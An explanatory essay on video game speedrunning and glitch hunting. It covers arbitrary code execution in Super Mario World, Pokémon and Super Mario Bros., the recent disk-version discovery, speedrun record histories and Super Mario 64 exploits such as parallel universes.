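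Nothing is connected to the console at that address, so the processor executes the last value on its data lines, which is 01. Masterjun chose his button presses on the preceding frames so that the resulting instructions would lead the processor to the controllers. On the last five frames of input, the controllers supply a program that changes the game mode. Between steps, the program waits for the next frame's input and then jumps back eight bytes to read it.

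A player called Jeffw356 found a version of the warp that used the positions of objects, and performed it on an emulator. Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) reported that SethBling did it on an original console in January 2015 and finished in 5 minutes 59.6 seconds. One reader commented that SethBling's best time without the warp was 9 minutes 58.88 seconds, so even his early attempts with it saved about four minutes. Another wrote that he had made an emulator script that showed where each object should go, and then memorised the positions.

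That first human route also depended on Yoshi eating a Chuck and on shells whose positions the processor read as code. According to an explanation quoted in *Super Mario World “Credits Warp”* (Bramus, 2015), the player also had to prepare by placing a switch on an exact pixel and breaking two blocks at nearly exact heights. Otherwise, the processor would execute random data and crash before it reached the shells.

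In February 2015 the runner Carlsagan42 got the time below two minutes, according to freek.dev. Progress was slower after that. *Super Mario World Speedrunner Beats Game in Under a Minute* reported that SethBling beat the record of 1 minute 13 seconds in January 2018. *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (Key, 2018) gives SethBling's new time as 54 seconds and describes a set-up with four controllers.

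The category is called "0 Exit" because the player reaches the credits without completing a level. SethBling had cut his time to 41.350 seconds by 29 April 2020. On 11 June, the Brazilian runner FURiOUS finished in 41.022, according to Guinness World Records' *Super Mario World 0 exit completed in 41.022 seconds to break record*. He considers placing Yoshi to spit out the red shells the hardest part. Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario World (0 Exit)* still listed his time in August 2026. Runners have to apply to Guinness for recognition, so someone may have posted a faster run on the community's own leaderboard without applying.

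### Reaching the credits in other ways

The ending depends on a single byte, so players don't strictly need to run code to reach it. TASVideos' *NEW CREDITS WARP WITHOUT ACE FOUND BY AMARATICANDO* describes a glitch that writes to the game mode directly. The glitch leaves Yoshi holding a sprite in slot 28, although the game has only twelve slots. The table of horizontal positions starts at address E4, so the entry for slot 28 falls at 0100, where the game mode is stored. If the game writes a horizontal position for that slot, the position becomes the game mode. This is memory manipulation, a level shallower than the warp with shells. As in *Ocarina of Time*, players who already knew how to run code found a way to the credits that doesn't seem to require it.

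A tool-assisted run uses a deeper exploit and is much faster. In *Submission #5883*, Masterjun reaches the ending in 11.13 seconds by resetting the console at a moment that leaves the saved game damaged. A wrong value in the save makes the program unpack graphics from the wrong place. The program sets aside 3,072 bytes for the result but doesn't check whether it fits. The excess data spills through working memory until it reaches one of the few routines the game keeps there and replaces it with the player's code. The game runs this routine on every frame with sprites on the screen.

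### From a few bytes to a whole program

A runner needs only four bytes to reach the credits, but running a different game takes hundreds or thousands, far more than the twelve sprite slots can hold. The player therefore uses the first few bytes for a program that only loads a longer one.

In a small example from the guide to the five-game cartridge, the player places eight shells instead of four. Run as instructions, the shells' positions copy a number from register Y to an address, part of which is the third shell's position. They then add 1 to that position, so that the next number goes one place further along. The player sets each number with the second controller, holding down the buttons for one byte, touching a mushroom to run the code, and then changing the buttons for the next byte. The complete list has 74 bytes.

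These bytes go into the memory that keeps saved games when the console is off. They become a saved list of items for *Super Mario Bros. 3*, another game on the cartridge. The first item has a number that doesn't match any real item. When the player starts that game and uses this item, the game's code again reads past the end of a table and jumps into the list, where the remaining "items" are a program by a player called MrCheeze. Depending on which buttons the player holds, the program plays the game's credits or starts another game on the cartridge, such as the original *Super Mario Bros.* in its last level.

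SethBling loaded a much longer program by hand, a version of the 2013 phone game *Flappy Bird* that the programmer p4plus2 had written for the purpose. *Decaying Plastic Play*, an essay on the project, dates the video of this to 28 March 2016. Burden explains in *YouTuber Manually Creates Flappy Bird in Super Mario World* that SethBling first used red shells to write a short program, which he ran by collecting an extra life. He could then store each byte without shells, by walking Mario to the horizontal position that corresponded to it and doing a spin jump. According to The Next Web (2016), he had also changed the coin counter to display Mario's position so that he didn't have to judge it by eye.

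SethBling's *Flappy Bird* code was 331 bytes long, and he told viewers that these bytes were "processor instructions" (Fortune, 2016). The preparation took about 20 minutes and the whole project less than an hour. Hackaday's *Hacking Flappy Bird by Playing Mario* (2016) calls it most impressive that he did this entirely by hand, since others working on such exploits often used modified controllers. In the video's description, listed in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on SNES Code Injection*, SethBling claimed to be the first human to complete an exploit of this kind.

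Machines had done this two years earlier, in January 2014, when the TASBot team showed a tool-assisted run by Masterjun that turned *Super Mario World* into versions of *Pong* and *Snake*. They showed it at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity event for speedrunners. Masterjun (2014) says in *Submission #4156* that the run is the same as his fastest run to the credits for about the first 100 seconds. The two runs differ only in what he loads once he has control.

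The loading is fast because the player's code can read the controllers several times per frame, while the game reads them only once. Masterjun's program read eight controllers three times per frame, at two bytes per controller, for a total of 48 bytes per frame. At that rate, all of *Flappy Bird* would load in seven frames, or less than an eighth of a second. He could have read the controllers 30 times per frame, but limited himself to three so that the run would work with TASBot.

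A commenter in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Super Mario World Credits Warp Explained* describes the general method, which loads programs in stages. The first program may read only a few bits of controller input at a time. It loads a second program that reads faster, and the second loads the game or picture that the audience will see. Each stage is less restricted than the one before. The first program can use only bytes that an object's position can produce, while the last can use any instruction the processor has.

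At the same event in January 2015, TASBot loaded a playable copy of *Super Mario Bros.* into *Super Mario World*. The team brought in the original graphics but reused the sounds of *Super Mario World*, which kept the program short. A year later, the *Super Mario Maker* demonstration loaded its code while the game was running, whereas earlier demonstrations had stopped the game before replacing it. In *Submission #10588*, IgorOliveira66X (2026) presented a *Super Mario World* code execution showcase that lasts 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with less than two and a half minutes for Masterjun's 2014 run.

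### A bag of items and a pipe

In *Pokémon Red* and *Blue* (Game Boy, 1996), players start from the list of items in their bag rather than from objects in a level. The game stores each entry as a pair of bytes, one for the type of item and one for the quantity, and stores the number of entries separately. If a glitch makes this number too large, the menu continues past the end of the bag and displays whatever follows in memory as more items. The player can then change that data by moving these "items" around or throwing some away. Players redirect the exit of a building this way, as in Patashu's example.

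The bag can also hold a program. The player selects bytes by choosing which items to carry and how many of each, then uses another glitch to make the processor run those bytes as code. The menu has no time limit, so the player doesn't have to stop on an exact pixel. Some quantities take a long time to collect, though, and not every combination of items makes a useful instruction.

For anything larger, the player again loads a second program through the controls. The Game Boy has eight buttons, so each reading gives one byte, from 00 if the player holds none of them to FF if the player holds them all. The HN Theater commenter says that a demonstration in *Pokémon Yellow*, a later version of the game, took a while because it loaded a picture and music this way. Its author made the wait more entertaining by displaying the bytes as they arrived, along with a message from the original game warning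 the player not to mess with the program. In 2015 TASBot used *Pokémon Red* to show the event's live chat on the screen as viewers typed it.

The *Super Mario Bros. 3* exploit, on the older NES, is closer to the credits warp. According to Hackaday, the player moves objects on the screen to put the right values into memory, then uses a glitch in a pipe to make the processor run those values as code. The code usually loads the princess's chamber, where the game ends. Hackaday described the method as simpler to perform than the one in *Super Mario World*, and the record at the time was around three minutes. In 2016 TASBot finished the game in less than a second, using almost 8,000 inputs per second.

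In all of these games, the processor executes data that the designers meant for something else, such as the position of a shell or the contents of a bag. Each exploit needs data that the player can set freely enough and a fault that makes the processor execute it. Most games give players plenty of data to change, but suitable faults are harder to find. In *Super Mario World*, the fault was a lookup past the end of a table, and the address found there had to lead, by way of a shell and some eggshell, to data the player controlled. If the bytes beyond the table had been different, the same mistake might only have crashed the game.

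A player can also use one game to supply code and data that another lacks. In a tool-assisted run on TASVideos, the player gains control of *Super Mario Bros. 3*. Instead of going to its credits, he writes code into the console's memory and sets a starting world for *Super Mario Bros.*, then swaps the first game for the second.

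## Why did Super Mario Bros. take forty years to yield code execution?

Until 2026, nobody had run their own code in the original *Super Mario Bros.* without help from another cartridge. On its own, the game seemed to offer runners nothing deeper than better movement and a few wrong warps, which they refined for decades. The American runner Niftski set the current any% record of 4 minutes 54.299 seconds on 31 October 2026. The best run thought possible under the rules is two frames faster, at 4:54.265, according to 24 Канал's *Смішний маскарад обернувся історичним проривом*, a Ukrainian news report.

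### From ten minutes to five

The earliest recorded speedrun dates from April 1999, when a Japanese player called Casion finished in 9:51 on an emulator. By early 2004 the record was 5:14. Runners play only eight of the 32 levels by using two warp zones, which are shortcuts that the designers hid. Twin Galaxies banned glitches in this game too, and the record under its rules fell slowly to just over 5:05. Andrew Gardikis, known as andrewg, then submitted a run to Speed Demos Archive, which allowed glitches. His 5:00.355 of April 2007 used a wall jump and a wrong warp. Runners have taken more than nineteen years to save another six seconds.

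| Date | Any% record | Runner | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | 9:51 | Casion | Earliest recorded run |
| January 2004 | 5:14 | Scott Kessler | |
| April 2007 | 5:00.355 | andrewg | Wrong warp in level 4-2, wall jump in 8-4 |
| December 2010 | 4:59.690 | andrewg | First run under five minutes |
| July 2013 | 4:58.159 | andrewg | Faster 4-2 wrong warp |
| June 2014 | 4:57.693 | Blubbler | Bullet Bill glitch |
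| October 2016 | 4:57.194 | Kosmic | Flagpole glitch in two levels |
| September 2018 | 4:55.913 | Kosmic | Shortcut through a pipe in 1-2 |
| November 2020 | 4:55.430 | Niftski | Faster Bullet Bill glitch |
| April 2021 | 4:54.948 | Niftski | Flagpole glitch in 8-1 |
| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | Niftski | "Lightning 4-2" |
| December 2025 | 4:54.415 | averge11 | Better play in the last level |
| June 2026 | 4:54.365 | LeKukie | The same |
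| August 2026 | 4:54.332 | Niftski | The same |
| October 2026 | 4:54.299 | Niftski | The same |

All the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* together save only about eight seconds over the glitchless record, which GamesRadar+'s *A new Super Mario Bros speedrun world record is just 12 frames* reported as 5:02.685. In *Ocarina of Time*, a single new glitch could take minutes off the record.

### The 21-frame rule

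In every level but the last, the game checks only once every 21 frames, or about every 0.35 seconds, whether the player has finished. GamesRadar+ compares this to waiting for a bus, since running to the stop doesn't help if the bus hasn't arrived.

Suppose the game checks on frames 987 and 1,008 whether the player has finished the level. A player who finishes on frame 1,000 waits eight frames for the next level to begin. If the player learns to finish 12 frames sooner, on frame 988, the next level still begins on frame 1,008 and the improvement saves no time. If the player gains one more frame and finishes on frame 987, the next level begins 21 frames sooner.

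Runners call each of these intervals a frame rule. A trick in the first seven levels saves a whole number of frame rules or nothing, so a runner can play measurably better for months without improving the record. Frame rules also make the enemies more predictable. Enemies act on numbers from a formula, and these numbers repeat if the runner matches the frame rules of an earlier run.

The last level, 8-4, has no such rule. The clock stops when Mario touches the axe behind the final boss, Bowser, so every frame saved in the level shortens the run.

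### Three tricks

The wrong warp in 4-2 saves the most, about five seconds. This level contains the second warp zone, which the designers meant players to reach by climbing a vine, which is slow. The game stores the destination of both vines and pipes in one value in memory, and changes it as the player moves through the level. If Mario is 20 pixels further forward on the screen than normal, he can enter a nearby pipe while the value is still set to the vine's destination, and the pipe takes him to the warp zone. Runners gain the 20 pixels by bumping into objects while moving backwards, which pushes Mario forward on the screen. Andrewg's first version needed three bumps. A version with two, "fast 4-2", saved a frame rule, but darbian, who held the record for much of the period from 2015 to 2018, estimated in 2016 that he succeeded at it about 3% of the time.

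The flagpole glitch saves a frame rule at the end of a level. Normally Mario grabs the pole, lowers the flag and walks into a castle. If the player gets him slightly inside the block at the foot of the pole, the game skips lowering the flag. To do this, the player must land Mario on a precise pixel without holding certain buttons, according to Kotaku.

In 8-2, runners get into that block by bouncing off a Bullet Bill, an enemy that flies out of a cannon, and the game skips Mario's walk to the castle. The cannon has to fire as early as possible, so runners wait on the title screen for a set time before starting the run. In 2016, Darbian could do the Bullet Bill glitch about one time in ten.

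The wrong warp is an exploit of progress and the other two are exploits of movement, so by 2014 human record runs already contained every level of exploit they contain today. Later improvements came from using the same tricks in more stages or doing them faster.

### From tool-assisted runs to human ones

Makers of tool-assisted runs used the flagpole glitch for years while people thought it impossible in real time. In 2016 sockfolder, who had co-discovered Ganondoor, found a method humans could perform consistently, and Kosmic set a record with it that October. In 2018 HappyLee described a faster way through World 4-2, but runners considered it too hard for a human. KingOfJonnyBoy found another way to do it, by bumping into a coin block and then wall-jumping up to the pipe. Niftski first tried this "Lightning 4-2" in 2021 and set a record with it in September 2023. Both tricks entered record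 runs after somebody found an easier way to get the same result and runners practised it.

With that run, Niftski became the first human to match the best possible frame rule in all seven levels before 8-4, according to GamesRadar+'s *There's a new Super Mario Bros speedrun world record*. He was then 22 frames behind the best tool-assisted run. His next record took 490 days and saved four frames (GamesRadar+'s *It took 490 days, but the Super Mario Bros speedrun world record*). Runners have since set seven more records, and these eight records saved a total of 20 frames, a third of a second.

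All of these frames came from 8-4, where many tricks require consecutive inputs on exact frames. By August 2026, runners had perfected every part of the game separately and only had to combine them in one run, according to GamesRadar+'s *The "greatest speedrun accomplishment of all time" is in sight*. Nerves may now matter as much as technique. Niftski set the October record dressed as Mario and imitating his voice, because supporters had donated $1,000 for it, and he told viewers that the act had kept him from getting nervous (Bailey, in *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record*).

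The supposed limit of 4:54.265 comes from a 2019 tool-assisted run by Maru370, which beat the previous best by one frame. HappyLee's 2011 run was faster, at 4:54.032, but it relies on pressing left and right at the same time, which an unmodified controller doesn't allow and the rules for human runs forbid. Nobody has proved that 4:54.265 is the minimum, but a gain of only one frame suggests that there was little left to find with the known tricks.

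Darbian had noticed the pattern by February 2018, when Kosmic beat his record by 66 milliseconds. He told Motherboard that a game's options for improvement shrink as the time falls, and this has remained true of the record itself.

### A crash in the sequel

In *Super Mario Bros. 1 ACE FAQ*, written before anyone knew whether the game also allowed code execution, a player who writes as -7 rejected the idea that the game was too simple for it. The program is smaller than most on the console, and a complete disassembly exists (a human-readable listing of its instructions), yet players kept finding new bugs.

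The best lead at the time started in a world outside the normal game. Players could already reach such worlds by swapping in the *Tennis* cartridge and taking a few steps, because *Tennis*, according to TASVideos, counts footsteps in the same byte that *Super Mario Bros.* uses for the starting world. According to -7, if the player kills Bowser with fireballs in world 253 of the disk version, which Nintendo sold in Japan, the game reads past the end of two lists and the processor jumps to address 2060 (in base 16, like the other addresses here). This address belongs to the picture chip rather than to memory, and nobody had managed to do anything useful from there.

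The breakthrough began by accident. On 13 March 2025, GamesRadar+ reported, a casual player called LuigiSidekick posted clips of the Japanese sequel *Super Mario Bros. 2*, better known elsewhere as *The Lost Levels*. In one clip, the game crashed in the last level. A player called Simplistic6502 saw it on 28 March and started to investigate. Four days later, on 1 April, alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025) submitted *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818*, a tool-assisted run that used the bug to execute code.

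The bug is in how the game finds room for large enemies. The game has a row of slots for enemies, each with a byte that is zero when the slot is free. Bowser and long firebars (rotating chains of fireballs) need two slots, so the program searches the row for a second zero, but it doesn't check where the row ends. If every slot is full, the program continues through memory to the next zero and writes a number there.

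In *The Lost Levels*, the first such overflow fills an unused byte. The second can change the type of a green Koopa, a kind of turtle, because the Koopa's type number is 0. The new number is outside the designers' list, so when the game looks up what the enemy should do, it jumps to an address just before where it stores the controllers' input.

The original game has the same bug, but alexyweb and colleagues wrote that none of its levels would let a player create the faulty enemy, and that the cartridge version would probably crash even if one did. *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, a version made in 1986 to promote a Japanese radio programme, looked vulnerable. 8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues (2025) used the bug there that December, in *FDS All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros. "game end glitch" in 05:09.690*.

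### Why the disk version?

Threecreepio decided to check the original anyway, though "confident that it was of course not possible", according to the team's account on TASVideos. The version chosen was the one for the Famicom Disk System, an add-on that let the Japanese model of the console load games from disks. This version differs from the cartridge in three ways that mattered.

The disk version's program can be changed while it runs, because the add-on copies it from the disk into 32 kibibytes of ordinary, unprotected memory. The disk version also keeps running after BRK, an instruction that interrupts the program, whereas alexyweb and colleagues expected BRK to trap the cartridge version in an endless loop. BRK's code is 00, and zeros are common in working memory, so a processor that starts executing working memory by mistake is likely to reach one.

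The third difference is the Minus World, a glitched level that players reach through a warp zone. On the cartridge, it is a copy of the underwater level 7-2, and the pipe at its end leads back to its start, so nobody can finish it (Super Mario Wiki's *Minus World*). On the disk, the game reads part of its own program as the level's enemy list, so the level contains many Bowsers. The disk version also has an exit, which leads to two more levels. Completing the second of these ends the game, as TASVideos notes, even though the screen still shows the message about another castle.

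The overflow was possible in principle with plenty of Bowsers, but threecreepio couldn't get the right enemies to appear together. In underwater levels, Mario can't stomp on enemies, and enemies that collide don't turn round. From April to October 2025, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies the game would produce, giving up and coming back several times. On Christmas Day, a group formed that included Simplistic6502 and Kosmic, the former record holder.

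One problem was that a single Goomba, a small walking enemy, went left. If it had gone right, it would have filled the last free slot just as a Bowser appeared. While talking with Kosmic, threecreepio remembered that finishing the game unlocks a harder second quest, in which beetles replace the Goombas. These beetles turn to face the player when they land, and the one that replaces this Goomba starts high in the air.

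### The chain

The finished tool-assisted run first goes through the Minus World to an ending, which unlocks the second quest. It then returns to the Minus World with Luigi, the second player's character, and swims past the flagpole to the Bowsers. The beetle lands, turns towards Luigi and fills the last slot. The first Bowser to overflow uses up two unused bytes. The second writes to the next zero in memory, which is the byte that records what Luigi is doing.

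That byte normally holds a number from 0 to 3, for states such as jumping or climbing, and it is 0 while he stands on the ground. The overflow replaces it with 84. The game ignores the highest bit when it looks up a state, so it treats 84 as 4, one past the end of the list. The value there sends the processor to 2060, the same address that -7 had led to.

The processor now takes its instructions from the picture chip. Most of the chip's outputs are useless for this, but one briefly shows the data the chip is using to draw moving objects. OnehundredthCoin had just written a test of this behaviour for emulator developers. At the right moment, the output is the vertical position of a nearby Blooper, a squid that the player can steer up or down. The next two addresses repeat this value, so the player can supply one instruction made of three identical bytes.

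OnehundredthCoin tried all 256 possibilities and found about 20 that changed something of interest. Threecreepio checked what each would do to the program. When all three bytes are 9C, the processor writes 08 to address 9C9C if Mario is playing and to 9C9D if Luigi is. Only the write to 9C9D is useful, so the run needs Luigi.

Address 9C9D is in the routine that moves power-ups such as mushrooms. The 08 replaces an instruction that checks the type of power-up with one that puts an extra byte on the stack, where the processor stores the address to return to after a routine. The player then resets the console. The altered program stays in memory, so a mushroom that has fully risen from its block now sends the processor to the wrong return address.

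This address is in working memory, 22 bytes before the controllers' input, and the processor has to execute everything in between. The run starts in level 3-1 because in 1-1 the number for the background mountains is also an instruction that would freeze the processor. In 3-1 the player kicks the shell of one winged Koopa into another, which changes a dangerous byte to a harmless one, and stands at an exact position when the mushroom comes out. After that, the controllers supply one instruction per frame. Twelve instructions are enough to set the game's state to the last world with a castle just finished, and the game then displays the ending.

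Kosmic has made this work on a real console at least three times, but not reliably. When the console powers on, its processor and picture chip fall into one of four relative timings, and in one of them the processor reads a different value. Consoles with older picture chips can't produce the needed value at all.

Because the method changes the program, it can't work on a cartridge. The cartridge version may still have some other route to code execution. The only known one is the older trick of swapping cartridges, which OnehundredthCoin had already used to show a music video inside the game on a real console, according to TASVideos.

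### Slower than playing the game

Kosmic published a video about the find in spring 2026. According to HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years*, the shortest route to the ending by code execution takes 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 20 seconds longer than the human record for playing through the levels. Code execution has not saved time in any category so far, and it needs such precise inputs that only tool-assisted runs can do it.

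Code execution is a slower way to finish the game than a much shallower exploit of the same version. Years earlier, klmz's tool-assisted run, *FDS Super Mario Bros. "-3 stage ending" in 02:46.28*, had reached the ending after the Minus World. The code execution run must reach that same ending to unlock the second quest, so it has already finished the game once before it can finish it by reprogramming.

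In *The Lost Levels*, the code execution run was faster than ordinary play, but by so little that TASVideos debated whether it should replace the ordinary record. Its judge listed the two separately, reasoning that a skip can be major in nature without saving much time. In *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668*, HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) have since improved the run by nine frames, so even with the deepest kind of exploit, runners were soon saving fractions of a second again.

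Kosmic told Polygon that the main point was having solved the problem, in an interview quoted in Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible*. Players can now also visit any level without cheat codes. Threecreepio has published tools for loading longer programs in stages, as players do in *Super Mario World*. The first stage goes into memory one bit per frame while the game is running, and Mario's movements can crash the game at any moment.

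Not everyone on TASVideos thought the find deserved so much attention. LarmaRatPatter pointed out that the run is neither the fastest nor the first to execute code in *Super Mario Bros.*, and called the distinction between it and the cartridge swap arbitrary. HappyLee, who worked on the run, answered that speedruns normally ban swapping. HappyLee has the better argument when the run is used as evidence that longer search finds new kinds of exploit. A swap brings in another program with its own bugs, whereas this run uses only what was on the disk. But runners have spent most of their effort on the cartridge version, where the claim still lacks evidence.

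### Why nobody found it sooner

The bug had been in the program since the 1980s, and anyone with the disassembly could have read it, but it does nothing in normal levels. It needs an overcrowded row of enemies that exists only in a glitched level of one version, and only after the player has finished the game. Someone who found all this earlier would have sent the program to an address where nobody trusted the available tools. OnehundredthCoin's tests showed that the most popular emulators reproduced this part of the picture chip with small errors.

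Runners also had little reason to look there, since a route this long could never have improved their times. The search began when a crash in another game showed that the shared bug was dangerous, and even then it took most of a year. threecreepio had full control 15 minutes after first testing the change at 9C9D. In the discussion of the run, Patashu listed "SMB1 is too well studied to have ACE hiding in it" among the falsehoods that speedrunners believe.

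## How are glitches found, and did the search itself change?

The discovery of code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* began with a clip of a crash that most players could easily have overlooked, according to Infobae's *Después de 40 años encuentran un nuevo secreto en Super Mario Bros* (2026). Many searches start when somebody sees a game misbehave. Other players try to reproduce the glitch, and eventually one of them works out the cause. Finding a use for the glitch can then take years. Cook and colleagues point out that players often discover glitches by accident without seeing what they are good for, or decide that they are too hard to perform. Glitch hunters also try tricks that broke other games, because games often share code.

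### From shared recordings to source code

A *Doom* recording contained the exact inputs, so anyone who had one could repeat whatever had happened. Console players usually had only video, which shows the effect of a glitch, and had to guess the inputs. The term "tool-assisted" comes from a modified version of *Doom* that in 1999 let players record in slow motion and over several sessions.

Emulators brought such tools to console games. A save state is a copy of the emulated machine's entire state, which the player can return to at any time. Frame advance pauses the game after every frame. If a two-second trick comes ten minutes into a game, each attempt takes about ten minutes on a console but only two seconds from a save state. One hour in the emulator allows about as many attempts as 300 hours on the console.

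These attempts are only useful if the emulator behaves like the real machine. *TASBot*, a set of slides on tool-assisted runs (Albertini and Cecil, 2016), describes early emulators as highly inaccurate. Later ones aimed to match the hardware frame for frame. From 2009, enthusiasts also built devices that send recorded inputs to a real console, to check whether a run worked there.

Emulators also let players look into the game's memory. To find where a game stores the number of lives, for example, a player has the emulator record every value in memory, loses a life, and searches for values that have fallen by one. Repeating this a few times leaves only one location, which the player can then watch during play. Memory only shows what the program did in one attempt, but a disassembly lists the program's instructions, so players can work out what it would do in others.

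Knowing a game's exact rules can replace a lot of trial and error. In 2016 a team making a *Super Mario 64* run was struggling to repeat a punch that earlier runs had used to turn backward speed into forward speed. The trick fails if Mario's fist hits a wall. Tyler Kehne, a member of the team, worked out that the game tests a single point 50 units in front of Mario and registers a hit if that point is within 5 units of the wall. If Mario is *d* units from the wall and his direction is an angle *θ* away from facing it squarely, the punch hits the wall when 50 cos *θ* ≥ *d* − 5. From this and the shape of the walls, Kehne calculated which angles were possible at which speeds. The best angle required a speed between 393.7 and 400.1 units per frame, and TASVideos records that it saved the run one frame.

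Players also write scripts that try inputs automatically, which they call botting. In *Tool-assisted speedrunning*, Karnofsky quotes a player who, while making a *Mega Man 2* run, was stuck on one level for about a year and on another for almost a year. The player had found a way to make the screen scroll early with three copies of an item, and Bisqwit, the founder of TASVideos, later used a script to do it with two. Another player, FinalFighter, circulated the unfinished run in Japan to find people experienced in botting. One of them solved a second scrolling problem and saved 12 frames, and about a week later someone else found a solution that was 112 frames faster. The finished run beat the previous one by 28.21 seconds.

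Scripts need this kind of narrow question. An NES controller has eight buttons, which gives 256 possible inputs per frame and about 10²⁴ possible sequences over ten frames, or a sixth of a second. A script can't try them all, so a person has to decide where to search and what counts as success.

Some runners have instead automated route planning. Groß and colleagues describe how JaV, who plays the racing game *TrackMania Nations Forever*, used a genetic algorithm to choose the order of a track's checkpoints. Such a program generates many routes, keeps the best and varies them. This was one of the few cases in which an algorithm improved leaderboard times. But the program could only rearrange connections that JaV had given it, so it could not discover that a car could pass through a wall.

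Bounties give people a reason to keep looking. By November 2024 the runner Suigi held the records in all five main categories of *Super Mario 64*, and in early 2026 he offered $1,000 to the first person to beat one of them. GamesRadar+'s *$8,000 is on the line for the Super Mario 64 speedrunner* reported that donations had raised the sum to nearly $8,000. That bounty rewards better play with known tricks, but an earlier one in the same game was for a glitch that nobody could explain.

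### From 70 stars to none

*Super Mario 64* came out in 1996. Pocket Tactics' *Exploring Super Mario 64's legacy on its 30th birthday* reports more than 52,000 runs of the game on speedrun.com. The game requires 70 of its 120 stars before the last fight with Bowser. If a player has fewer, the staircase leading to him never ends.

The backwards long jump in *Super Mario 64* lets the player build up Mario's speed by jumping repeatedly. Near certain slopes, stairs or obstacles, the player makes Mario jump while he is facing away from the obstacle but moving towards it. He hits it and lands immediately, so he can jump again. Speed Demos Archive's *Super Mario 64* page estimates that each jump adds 45 to 50% to his speed. Twenty jumps therefore multiply his speed by more than a thousand, and it can keep growing until it exceeds the largest number the game can store.

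Mario can pass through walls at high speed because the game divides his movement in each frame into four steps and checks for a wall only at the end of each step. According to TASVideos, a step of 100 units can take him through a wall, which requires a speed of 400 units per frame. Enough speed also gets him past star doors and locked doors, so this movement exploit lets the player bypass the game's requirements for progress.

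The minimum number of stars needed to finish Super Mario 64 fell from 70 to 31, 16, 1 and finally 0. TASVideos links most of these numbers to an obstacle. In the 16-star route, players needed enough stars for the rabbit MIPS to appear, because they used him to pass a locked door on the way to the second Bowser level. The 1-star route didn't need MIPS, but still needed a star from Bowser's submarine. Swordless Link and Mitjitsu published the first 0-star TAS on 7 December 2007. Human runners now use backwards long jumps to pass through doors too. *Kanno breaks the Super Mario 64 6:30 barrier* reports a 0-star run of 6 minutes 29 seconds.

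Once runs no longer required stars, players still had to beat Bowser twice for the keys to two doors. The first key opens the castle basement, which also has a door at the bottom of the moat. The designers intended players to drain the moat before using that door. When Swordless Link and a player called AKA discussed what was left to improve, AKA said that only the moat door remained and that opening it was impossible.

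Players had already used modified copies of the game to show that the door works underwater. Mario only has to reach it while running, in the single frame before he starts to swim. The shape of the moat seemed to rule this out until 2015, when Kehne identified a glitch called parallel universes. The game stores Mario's position as a number with a very large range, but it checks for ground using a number with a smaller range, which starts again after 65,536 units. If Mario is fast enough to travel that far outside the map, he lands on an invisible copy of it.

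These copies have no water, according to Ukikipedia's *1 Key*, so Mario can run through them until he is level with the door and then return to the real map right in front of it. The game processes the door opening before it checks whether he is in water. Kehne and the player sonicpacker first demonstrated this with ten stars, which they needed to reach a place where Mario could build up enough speed. The team took more than another year to do it without the stars.

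The resulting run, "1 Key", appeared on 29 September 2016 and lasted 4 minutes 21.67 seconds. It was about 41 seconds (2,457 frames) faster than TASVideos' previously published run. By comparison, TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario 64* lists a 70-star run without the backwards long jump at almost 43 minutes.

The copies of the map also crashed the real console unless the player took precautions, such as keeping the camera in the original map. For most of the project nobody knew why, so the team learned by experiment how to avoid the crashes. Peter Fedak later worked out the cause.

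### Finishing without the jump button

In the A Button Challenge, players try to finish *Super Mario 64* while pressing A, the jump button, as few times as possible. Players were collecting ideas for it as early as 2001, according to Ukikipedia's *A Button Challenge*. Thiago Trujillo compiled an early list that came to about 263 presses for nearly all the stars. When the player pannenkoek2012 published his first video on the challenge in August 2013, the count was about 212. Four months later it was 118, and it is now 13 for all 120 stars in the first Japanese version.

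Time hardly matters here, so players can use exploits that would be too slow for a speedrun. In one case discussed on TASVideos, a method with one press takes about two minutes and a method with none takes 660 minutes. Karnofsky mentions a video in which Mario spends 12 hours gaining speed and then travels through parallel universes to collect a star with half a press. A half press means the player only needs to be holding the button when the level starts, so in a longer run the press may already have happened somewhere else. Other methods duplicate a pole or the objects that produce coins.

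In May 2024 a player called Marbler became the first to beat Super Mario 64 without pressing A, collecting 70 stars. Time Extension's *Someone Has Just Beaten Super Mario 64 Without Pressing The A Button* (2024) credits techniques that several other players had researched. To gain height, Marbler pressed B to make Mario dive and then pressed it again to cancel the dive, which produces a small jump. Automaton's *Super Mario 64 was just beaten without pressing the A button* reports that the run took 86 hours. Marbler used Nintendo's Wii version because every other version still requires one press.

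The two objectives led players to different exploits in the same program, although some exploits were useful for both. Parallel universes, for example, helped save a key in one kind of run and a button press in the other. A player who cared only about time would have had no reason to examine a method that takes 11 hours instead of two minutes, and might never have discovered its other uses.

### The upward warp

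Anything that lifts Mario without a jump is valuable in the A Button Challenge, so its players took an interest in an accident from 2013. The runner DOTA_Teabag was racing another player and collecting coins in the level Tick Tock Clock when Mario suddenly shot upwards. TheGamer's *How Ionizing Particle Outer Space Helped Super Mario 64 Speedrunner Save Time* explains that players thought this was impossible without a ceiling for him to grab.

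In August 2015, SiliconANGLE (2015) reported that pannenkoek2012 was offering $1,000 to anyone who could reproduce the warp. According to CheatCC, he wanted a recording of the inputs from an emulator so that players could inspect the code at the moment the warp happened, which they could not do with another video.

His own tests led to the best-known explanation. Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit, Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* (2021) gives Mario's height before and after the warp as C5837800 and C4837800 in base 16. The two numbers differ in one bit, a single 0 or 1 in memory. The console stores heights in a form of scientific notation, and this bit is part of the exponent. Changing it divides the height by four, from −4,207 to −1,051.75, which moves Mario up more than 3,000 units.

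Many accounts, including Hackaday's and that of Forward and colleagues, attribute the change to a cosmic ray, a particle from space that can disturb electronics. The game's experts reject this in a TASVideos forum thread from about late 2020. One of them, nim, called it a theory from YouTube comments. Some participants suspected a tilted cartridge, but nim answered that tilting has different and easily recognisable effects. Someone had bought DOTA_Teabag's console and found nothing wrong with its processor. Still, nim thought there might be an undiscovered defect elsewhere in the hardware, since another runner's console often produces similar glitches. Another possibility was an electrical disturbance while the console was reading Mario's animation from the cartridge.

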